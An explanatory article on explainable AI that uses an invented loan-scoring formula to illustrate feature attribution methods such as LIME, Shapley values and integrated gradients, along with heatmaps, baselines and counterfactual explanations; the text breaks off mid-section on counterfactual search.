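# How machine-learning outputs are explained to the people who use them

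## What does an ordinary machine-learning system tell its user, and what does it leave out?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of giving people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning systems. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use such programs to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to help with diagnoses. The people who receive the outputs usually get an answer, sometimes with a number, but no reasons.

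Older AI programs had less of this problem because people wrote their rules, and a program could list the ones it had used. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show the rules behind a diagnosis. Users often wanted more than this. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of the US military research agency's work on the subject, write that a summary of a program's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation, and that the rule-based programs proved too brittle for real-world problems anyway. The methods that replaced them, including deep neural networks, perform much better, but they form their own internal representations during training, which people find very hard to read. In a black-box model, a person cannot follow how the input leads to the output. The usual cause is complexity.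 Another cause, according to *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), is that some developers claim the model as a trade secret.

The international standards organisation, ISO (2025), now has a technical specification on methods of explanation and the aims they serve for different groups, including end users.

### From loan records to a refusal

Take an invented lender. It holds records of past borrowers and knows which of them repaid. From each record it takes a few measured properties, called features: income in thousands, debt as a percentage of income, and the number of missed payments. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in a formula until the scores fit the records as well as they can, with high scores for people who repaid and low scores for people who did not. The result is the model, which engineers also call the learned function:

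f = 60 + 0.5(income − 40) − 0.4(debt − 30) − 8·missed − 0.4·missed·(debt − 30)

The lender approves applicants who score 50 or more, so a higher score is better for the applicant. In many other credit models, a higher score is worse. The example model in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender rejects anyone whose estimate is above a threshold.

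The formula is easy to follow except for the last term, which multiplies two features together. Each extra point of debt lowers the score by 0.4 for someone who has never missed a payment and by 0.8 for someone who has missed one. The additional loss comes from the two features together, which makes it hard to divide a score among the features that produced it.

Now an applicant comes along with an income of 30, debt of 45 percent and one missed payment. The model computes

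f = 60 + 0.5(−10) − 0.4(15) − 8(1) − 0.4(1)(15) = 35

and the lender refuses. A second person, the reference applicant, has an income of 40, debt of 30 percent and no missed payments. Every term after the first is then zero, so the score is 60 and the lender approves. Many methods of explanation need some case to compare with, and the reference applicant will serve as that case.

This model has only three features and five numbers, so anyone who has the formula can see how it produces a score. The applicant does not have the formula, and suppose that the loan officer does not either. The example is small so that a reader can check any explanation against the formula that produced the score, which is seldom possible with a commercial model.

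The formula itself never reaches a screen. The applicant gets a message:

> Thank you for your application. We are unable to offer you a loan.

The loan officer sees rather more:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 |
| Debt (% of income) | 45 |
| Missed payments | 1 |
| Score | 35 |
| Minimum for approval | 50 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |

The last line is a recommendation, and Tajouri and colleagues insist on that word because most systems that people call decision tools only suggest something that a person may follow or ignore. The officer still has to decide, using a number and three facts about the applicant.

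Other systems differ mostly in the form of the output. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) for the US standards institute NIST, a recommendation system's output is a list of films and an automated car's output is the driving itself. In Gunning and Aha's diagram of the ordinary pipeline, a learning process turns training data into a learned function, and the user receives the words "This is a cat" and a probability of 0.93.

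### The questions the output leaves open

That diagram shows the user with six questions: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

The loan officer could ask why the score is 35 and not 50, given that the applicant has missed only one payment. The officer could also ask which kinds of borrower the score works well for, whether this applicant is one of them, and, if the debt figure on file is out of date, whether correcting it would change the score. An experienced officer can guess at some of the answers, and would probably guess that the missed payment lowered the score. That may be right, but nothing on the screen helps the officer check it.

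Failures are especially hard to spot from single outputs. In the lender's formula, for example, the product term makes missed payments raise the score when an applicant's debt is below 10 percent of income. At 5 percent, each missed payment adds 2 points. An officer could work through refusals like the one above for years without coming across this, because each screen shows one applicant and one score.

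The six questions reflect what a research agency expected its users to ask. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people with little or no experience of AI ask their own. They interviewed 24 people in German about either an Austrian algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, which was never put into live use, or a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall. Most were people whom such a system would affect, such as job-seekers and retirees, or people who would work with it, such as employment counsellors and carers. Each had two 15-minute periods to question the interviewer before voting on whether to adopt the system.

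They asked what mistakes the system was likely to make and how reliable its predictions were. They also asked why anyone wanted to deploy it, who was responsible for it, how people could misuse it, whether the data were correct, and how it would handle a particular case they had in mind. People who saw high risks in a system tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

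Many of the technical questions matched a list that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. This is weak evidence of what lay people want, because the interviewers gave participants a version of that list for the second period. The questions about purpose and responsibility are stronger evidence because they were not on the list. But the participants were voting on a whole system, and someone who has just been refused may care more about the 35 than about why the bank bought the software.

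When a lender can't explain a credit decision, customers may suspect discrimination. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithms or the difference. Other customers reported similar experiences, and many suspected sex discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, but it did find the issuing bank's customer service and transparency deficient.

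At the department's request, the bank reviewed its decisions on everyone who had complained to the regulator, and in each case it could name the factors responsible, including income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The bank could therefore explain its decisions, at least to a regulator after the fact, but its customers had seen only a credit limit and guessed at the reasons.

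### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information given to a user about why the model produced an output, beyond the output and its confidence score. People offer several other things in its place that don't give the user this information.

A confidence score is the output most easily confused with an explanation. The 0.93 beside the cat measures how strongly the model favours that label, but it doesn't show whether the ears or the sofa in the background decided the result. Similarly, the lender's score shows how far the applicant fell below the cutoff. But an applicant with an income of 10, debt of 55 percent and no missed payments also scores exactly 35, so the score doesn't show whether a missed payment contributed to the refusal.

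Phillips and colleagues treat confidence as separate from explanation, under the heading of "knowledge limits". A system should hold back when it is outside its proper domain or too unsure of its answer, as when a bird classifier receives a blurred photograph. The separation is a little unclear, since they count the reply that a picture contains no bird as both an answer and an explanation. They distinguish more strictly between whether the output is correct and whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached it. A lender can be right to refuse someone and still give a false account of how its model reached that decision. It can also give a true account of a mistaken refusal, which may be more valuable because it can help the loan officer find the mistake.

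Documentation describes the system as a whole, including where the training data came from, how the developers tested the model, and what they built it for. Phillips and colleagues deliberately define explanation broadly enough to include such documentation, along with model cards, which are standard fact sheets about a model. Documentation answers several of the questions that Schmude's participants raised, but not the applicant's. After the Apple Card affair, for example, the card's website began to list the kinds of data that the bank uses, such as credit reports and disposable income, but every customer saw the same list, whatever their credit limit.

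An explanation also differs from a justification, and this difference matters more. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation recounts what actually happened in the decision process, while a justification offers reasons for accepting the result. The lender might tell its applicant that its credit policy protects people from debts they cannot afford. That could be true, and a reasonable person might accept it, but the lender could write the same thing if its formula ignored missed payments. A justification can also be a cover story that gives the recipient acceptable reasons "instead of the true reasons". Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it hires nearby to support the local economy, but the address may be a proxy for wealth or ethnicity.

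Babic and colleagues make much the same distinction, between the reasons that led to a decision and the reasons that make it a good one, and they favour justification. In their view, a reliable model with a sound ethical case behind it deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. People take paracetamol, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. This argument has some force when the question is whether a bank should use a model at all. It is less help to an officer who suspects an error in one file, or to an applicant who wants to know what to do before applying again, because they need to know what the model did with the numbers.

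### Kinds of explanation

Local explanations concern a single output, while global explanations concern the model's behaviour as a whole. In Tajouri and colleagues' credit example, a local explanation attributes one refusal mainly to recent defaults and low income, with a stable job counting slightly in the applicant's favour. Their global explanation is a bar chart of how much each feature matters on average across all applicants, with recent defaults at the top. The chart may not explain a particular applicant's refusal, because a feature that matters little on average can still decide an individual case.

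Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, called interpretable models, can be read directly. A small decision tree, for example, is a chain of questions, such as whether the applicant has missed more than one payment, and anyone can trace an application through it to the result. A black-box model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. LIME, a widely used procedure of this kind, runs the trained model on many slightly altered copies of one application and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. The user sees that formula's weights.

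Babic and colleagues regard this as rationalisation. They argue that the formula LIME fits around one refused applicant will generally not suit the next, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. That is a good reason not to apply a local explanation to other people's cases, but it does not settle whether the explanation is right about the applicant it was made for. The answer depends on the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model actually did, and an explanation can look plausible without being faithful.

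The form of the explanation depends on the user's question. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of user experiments, Haag (2026) pairs "why" and "why not" questions with feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. A user who asks how to get a different result needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. A user who asks which other cases the model treats the same way can look at similar cases from the data.

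Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives permutation feature importance as its example of a model-agnostic method, which works on any model. To apply it to the lender's model, an analyst would shuffle the missed-payment counts among past applicants, so that most people end up with somebody else's, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The analyst needs past records and the ability to run the model, but doesn't need to know how it works inside. A model-specific method depends on the internal structure of one type of model. For example, researchers can analyse the features that a neural network has learned. An outside auditor who can submit applications to the lender's system but cannot see inside it can use only model-agnostic methods.

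## How can an output be divided among the features that produced it?

The refused applicant scores 35 and the reference applicant scores 60. Feature attribution is meant to divide this 25-point difference among income, debt and the missed payment, to show the loan officer how much each one contributed.

Changing each feature on its own gives contributions that don't add up to the 25-point difference between the two applicants. For the reference applicant, lowering income to 30 takes away 5 points, raising debt to 45 takes away 6, and adding a missed payment takes away 8, for a total of 19. For the refused applicant, restoring the income adds 5 points, restoring the debt adds 12, and removing the missed payment adds 14, for a total of 31. The last term of the formula is zero unless debt and missed payments both differ from the reference, so its 6 points are left out of the first total and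 counted twice in the second.

Most of the methods below can start from mixtures of the two people. With three features there are eight of them:

| Taken from the refused applicant | Income | Debt | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Income | 30 | 30 | 0 | 55 |
| Debt | 40 | 45 | 0 | 54 |
| Missed payment | 40 | 30 | 1 | 52 |
| Income, debt | 30 | 45 | 0 | 49 |
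| Income, missed payment | 30 | 30 | 1 | 47 |
| Debt, missed payment | 40 | 45 | 1 | 40 |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 1 | 35 |

### LIME: fitting a line near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes its altered copies by switching off parts of the case. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out. Copies that resemble the original count for more when LIME fits its linear formula to the model's outputs. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

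L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are still on, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks as the copy gets further from the case. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any formula with more than K terms, so the user never sees more than K words or patches.

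For the loan, switching a feature off can mean giving it the reference applicant's value, so the copies are the eight people in the table. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting formula gives income −5, debt −10 and the missed payment −12, a total of −27. With equal weights for all eight copies, the shares are −5, −9 and −11. With weights that fall off very steeply, they approach −5, −12 and −14. The shares therefore depend on how wide the neighbourhood is, which someone has to choose because neither the applicant's file nor the model determines it. With more features there are too many copies to run, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty.

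LIME can help people catch flaws in a model that its accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94 percent of the held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

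LIME cannot explain some kinds of model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of image patches can explain the label, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no straight line will fit it. LIME can at least measure how bad the fit is and report that to the user.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

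In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to the loan, his method adds the refused applicant's features one at a time, records how much the score changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Three features can be added in six orders, and each feature's share is its average effect over those orders. Income lowers the score by 5 points in all six, so its share is −5. Debt lowers it by 6 in the three orders where it comes before the missed payment and by 12 in the three where it comes after, so its share is −9. The missed payment lowers it by 8 when it comes before debt and by 14 when it comes after, so its share is −11. The three shares add up to −25. Debt and the missed payment together lower the score by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and each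 one's share includes 3 of those points.

In general, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and n is the number of features. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. In this example, these outputs are the scores in the table. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

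Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole difference. Two features that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares. A feature that never makes any difference must get zero. If the venture is the sum of two smaller ones, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in the two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) put LIME and several other methods into one framework. Each method explains an output as a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee called their own version SHAP and proved that, once the value function is fixed, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The starting value and the features' numbers add up to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. The third property, consistency, means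 that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its number does not fall. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties.

The conditions are reasonable, but splitting the 6 points evenly is still a convention rather than a fact about the lender's model. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested whether the convention matches people's intuition in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed 34 people recruited online a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An even split was the most common answer. This is only mild support for the convention, because the sample was small and the symptoms had identical roles, which made the case an easy one.

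### Getting round the cost

The bigger practical problem is that the number of subsets doubles with every feature, so 3 features need 8 runs of the model and 30 need more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all models.

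KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, estimates them with a regression like LIME's but with a particular set of weights. A copy with k of its n features switched on gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the fitted formula to match the scores of 60 and 35 exactly. For the loan, the other six copies all get a weight of one third, and the regression returns −5, −9 and −11. For larger models KernelSHAP runs only a sample of the copies. It needs no access to the inside of the model.

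TreeSHAP is exact and much faster, but it works only on decision trees and on models that sum many trees. When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. As it descends, it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf, so it covers all the subsets in one pass. For n features and T trees, each with up to L leaves and a depth of D, this cuts the work from the order of T·L·2ⁿ to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues explained one output of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

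Methods for estimating Shapley values are still improving. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) presents OddSHAP, which fits only the part of the value function that changes sign when the present and absent features are swapped. The rest cancels out of Shapley's formula, so fitting it would waste model runs. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values to a chosen precision for models built from products of single-feature terms.

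### Slopes and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different approach, because software can calculate their gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The lender's formula also has a gradient. At the refused applicant's values, it is 0.5 per thousand of income, −0.8 per point of debt and −14 per missed payment. Multiplying these by the applicant's differences from the reference applicant (−10, 15 and 1) gives −5, −12 and −14. These add up to −31, but the score fell by only 25.

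The error arises because a slope holds only at one point. The slope for debt is −0.8 for someone with a missed payment but −0.4 for the reference applicant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a worse case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit for the output, even though x alone produced it.

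Their remedy, integrated gradients, uses the average slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At a fraction α of the way from the reference applicant to the refused one, debt is 30 + 15α and the number of missed payments is α. The slope for debt is −0.4 − 0.4α, which averages −0.6. Debt rises by 15, so it contributes −9. The slope for missed payments is −8 − 6α, which averages −11. Missed payments rise by 1, so they contribute −11. Income again contributes −5, and the total is −25.

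The attributions always add up to the total change in output, f(x) − f(x′). A tiny step along the line from x′ to x changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the slope for that feature times the step in that feature. Adding up these products along the line for one feature gives its attribution, and adding them up for all features gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

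The line passes through cases that can't exist, such as a person with half a missed payment. The lender's formula can still calculate an output for them, but this method doesn't work at all for a decision tree, because the tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the loan because its interaction is a plain product, but they can disagree on other functions. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one at every point along the straight line between them. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger argument is that integrated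 gradients need relatively little computation, with 20 to 300 gradient calculations even for an image with thousands of pixels. They also offered a proof that the method is unique, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later gave four sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method.

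### Heatmaps for images

In an image every pixel is a feature, so the attributions can be shown as another image. The simplest example is the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The method calculates the slope of the network's raw score for one class, such as "cat", with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. Each pixel has a slope for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of the three, ignoring the sign. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The values don't add up to a meaningful total. As with all plain slopes, a feature that contributed a lot to the score can look irrelevant if changing it slightly no longer has much effect.

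Pixel maps can also fail to separate one class from another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation, a modified saliency map, looked almost the same for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. The type of image network they studied slides many small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where it responded. Their own method instead uses the grids from the last layer of filters, which tend to respond to things like parts of objects.

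Grad-CAM first calculates the slope of the "cat" score with respect to every cell of every grid, then averages the slopes within each grid to get that grid's weight. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero. Suppose two grids have weights of 2 and −1. A cell where they contain 3 and 4 gets 6 − 4 = 2 and lights up. If they contain 1 and 4 instead, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, which is set to zero, and the cell stays dark because whatever is there counts against "cat". Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the result over the photograph.

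In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the map is only 14 by 14 cells, so it can show that the area containing the cat mattered, but not whether the stripes or the ears did. They therefore multiply it by a pixel map, which restores the detail within the bright region.

### Compared with whom?

All the loan shares so far depend on the reference applicant. Suppose that person is replaced with someone who has the same income of 40 and no missed payments, but a debt of 45 percent. This person scores 54 and also gets a loan. The refused applicant is now 19 points behind, and the Shapley shares are income −5, debt 0 and missed payment −14. Debt's share has gone from 9 points to none, although the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same.

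Both answers are correct. The original baseline suits an officer who wants to know why this applicant failed when a typical one succeeds, and the new one suits an officer comparing this applicant with successful applicants who also have heavy debts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using the product of two inputs, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want anyone who publishes attributions to state the baseline as well.

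Some baselines produce misleading shares. A common default sets every feature to zero, which for the lender means a person with no income, no debt and no missed payments, who scores 52 and would get a loan. Against that baseline, the refused applicant's income of 30 gets a share of +15, as though it had helped. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns about this problem, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For photographs, the usual baseline is an all-black image, on the grounds that the network should detect nothing in it.

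An explainer can also average the results from many baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this gives the Shapley values for the whole background group. With the two reference people above, the shares are −5, −4.5 and −12.5, which add up to the difference between 35 and the two people's average score of 57. This avoids relying on a single invented person, but someone still has to choose the group. All past applicants and all approved applicants are both sensible choices, and they will usually give different shares.

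### When features move together

Suppose the lender's files also contain a flag for reminder letters, which the lender sends after every missed payment and at no other time. The formula ignores this flag. Should the flag get any of the 25 points?

The division depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Under the marginal, or interventional, definition, the explainer fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. The flag then never changes the score, so its share is 0. Under the conditional, or observational, definition, the explainer fills in absent features from people who share the known ones. Anyone with the flag has missed a payment, so knowing about the flag lowers the expected score as much as knowing about the missed payment would. If all other absent features keep the reference applicant's values, the shares become income −5, debt −10, missed payment −5 and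 flag −5.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the conditional way but approximated them in the marginal way because that was easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the conditional definition was wrong and that the marginal way was correct. They reasoned that SHAP values explain a computation, whose inputs cause its output, so one can find the effect of an input by setting it to a value and leaving the others as they were.

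*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model that predicted the progress of diabetes using only 3 of the 10 features in the data. The conditional method still gave non-zero shares to the other 7. Someone checking a model for discrimination could conclude from such shares that it used a feature it actually ignored.

The marginal method also has a serious problem, because it runs the model on people who can't exist, such as a borrower with a missed payment and no letter. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such invented cases for two correlated features, and many of them fall well outside the training data. This does no harm with the lender's short formula, which behaves the same way everywhere. But a large neural network may produce almost any output for a kind of case that was absent from its training data, and the method includes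 those outputs in its average.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both definitions are legitimate and that the choice should depend on the purpose. Their loan experiment used a model of default risk trained on records from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each definition, then reset them one by one to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model like this one, a feature's marginal share is exactly the change that comes from resetting it to the average.

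Their other experiment compared the two rankings more fairly. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one did. It suits a biologist, who wants to know about the disease and doesn't care which of several related genes the model used. The marginal definition is better suited to a refused borrower, because the bank's model made the decision.

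Practice is still divided between the marginal and conditional definitions. Recent versions of TreeSHAP use the marginal definition by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional one standard. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest marks for clarity to a variant that treats every absent feature as independent of all the others, although it produces even more combinations of features that no real person could have. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) covers a further option, which calculates the shares from a model of how the features cause one another. That would resolve the reminder letter case, but few lenders have such a model.

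### Interactions, and models that read text

According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), Shapley values can't show correlation or interaction between features on their own. An officer who sees −9 for debt and −11 for the missed payment can't tell that 6 of those 20 points exist only because the two occur together.

SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in their paper on tree-based models, show interactions by giving each pair of features its own number, in addition to the number for each feature. For the loan, the separate effects are −5 for income, −6 for debt and −8 for the missed payment, and the interaction between debt and the missed payment is −6. The total is still −25. An officer can learn more from these four numbers than from the three shares, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

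Interactions between words are hard to ignore in language models. The words in "never fails" each sound negative, but the phrase is praise. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that single-word methods give both words a positive score, which misses that the praise comes from the combination. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter and searching for those.

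However, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the language model for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too, and decision trees are good at learning that pattern. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the language model's output each time, trains a set of trees to predict those outputs, and extracts the important combinations of words from the trees. In the two tasks where they checked, about 200 combinations were enough to account well for the model's outputs.

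Across four datasets, the formulas from ProxySPEX predicted how the model responds when words are hidden about 15 to 25 percent better than the best single-word formulas. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP did worse on such tests than a constant guess. That comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, because the tests hide about half of the words, while Shapley's weights favour copies of the text with nearly all or nearly none of them. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. ProxySPEX also needs numerical scores from the model, which a commercial service may not provide.

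Attribution is also difficult when the output is text, because a language model produces one word at a time and each new word depends on the words before it. Suppose a model reads the applicant's file and writes "We must refuse because you missed a payment". An attribution for "payment" might give most of the credit to "missed", which the model had just written. That may correctly explain the last word, but it doesn't show how the file led to the refusal. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. It runs integrated gradients on the same model, prompt and answer and gets different attribution maps depending on which words may receive credit and which part of the answer is being explained.

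Context attribution scores only the material the model received, such as retrieved documents or earlier messages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to remove the highest-scoring passages and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences, because single words mean little by themselves, and uses a separate trained model to avoid querying the language model again for each explanation. A score for the sentence about the missed payment would be far more useful to the refused borrower than a score for the word "a".

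### Importance across all applicants

Global measures and attributions measure different things, although their charts often look alike. Permutation importance, a global measure, is how much the model's errors increase over the whole group when one feature's values are shuffled among past applicants. A feature can have high permutation importance but a share of zero for an applicant whose value matches the baseline.

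Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw the curve for missed payments, an analyst sets everybody's count to 0 and averages the scores, then does the same for 1, 2 and so on. If average debt is 30 percent, the lender's curve falls by a steady 8 points per missed payment. This average hides how the effect depends on debt. The first missed payment lowers the score by 14 points at a debt of 45 percent but raises it by 2 at a debt of 5 percent.

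Software for decision trees often reports gain, the total improvement in fit from all the splits on a feature. Lundberg and colleagues found that a feature's gain can go down when a model changes to depend more on that feature. Averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over many cases avoids this problem.

The reminder letter and the missed payment carry the same information, so their importance depends on how importance is defined. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives three definitions of a feature's importance for prediction. Marginal importance is the improvement from using the feature alone, so both would score high. Conditional importance is the improvement from adding the feature after all the others, so both would score zero, since each makes the other redundant. Shapley importance averages the improvement over every order in which the features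 can be added, which divides the credit between the two. An analyst who drops every feature with zero conditional importance would remove both and lose the information they share.

### Neither a cause nor advice

The share of −11 for the missed payment describes a calculation. It doesn't mean that missing a payment makes people likely to default. People may miss payments because they have lost their jobs, and the job loss may lead to default. When Janzing and colleagues call the inputs causes, they mean causes of the number that the computer produces. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing these with causes of the real-world outcome as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

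The applicant also can't tell from the shares what to do. Reducing debt to the reference level of 30 percent would add 12 points to the score, even though debt's share is −9, because the missed payment is still on file and makes each point of debt count double. The new score would be 47, and the lender would refuse again. The largest share belongs to the missed payment, which the applicant can't undo.

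## What would have had to be different for the output to change?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates such explanations with a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan had they earned £45,000. The customer learns something practical without having to understand the model. The EU's Court of Justice has since pointed to such statements as one possible way to explain an automated credit decision.

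The applicant in the loan example scored 35 and needed 50. Several changes would have made up the difference, but the most obvious one would not:

| What changes | Income | Debt | Missed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 45 | 1 | 35 | Refuse |
| Income | 60 | 45 | 1 | 50 | Approve |
| Debt | 30 | 26.25 | 1 | 50 | Approve |
| Missed payment | 30 | 45 | 0 | 49 | Refuse |
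| Missed payment, debt | 30 | 42.5 | 0 | 50 | Approve |
| Missed payment, income | 32 | 45 | 0 | 50 | Approve |

The missed payment had the largest Shapley share, but removing it alone leaves the score one point short of approval. Income had the smallest share, but a large enough raise would reverse the refusal on its own. A feature's share in a refusal therefore doesn't show whether changing that feature would lead to approval. The shares come from a comparison with someone who earns 40, so they don't show what happens to the score at an income of 60.

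### Large shares that change nothing

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han constructed a more extreme case in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020). A system with three features, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, computes A + B + 10AC + 10BC and acts if the result is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22 and the Shapley shares are 6, 6 and 10. C has the largest share, but it can never affect the decision. Whatever the value of C, the score is at least 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 if both are 0.

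An analyst can calculate Shapley values for the decision instead of the score. C then correctly gets zero, and A and B get half each. But A and B would also get half each in a system that acts only when both are present. Changing the decision requires removing both features in the first system but only one in the second, and the analyst can't tell from the shares which is the case.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often people refused credit could have won approval by changing one of the features listed in their explanation. They trained a simple linear model on a public credit dataset and listed the four features with the highest attribution scores for each refused person, as many US lenders do. In 77 percent of the SHAP lists and 93 percent of the LIME lists, the person could not have won approval by changing any single listed feature alone.

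Those figures are a little unfair to SHAP and LIME because they include people whom no list of single features could have helped. Of the people refused, 37 percent needed to change several features at once and 22 percent had no route to approval. Of the other 41 percent, only slightly more than half got a feature from SHAP that would have worked, and less than a fifth got one from LIME.

### Searching for the nearest approval

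Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

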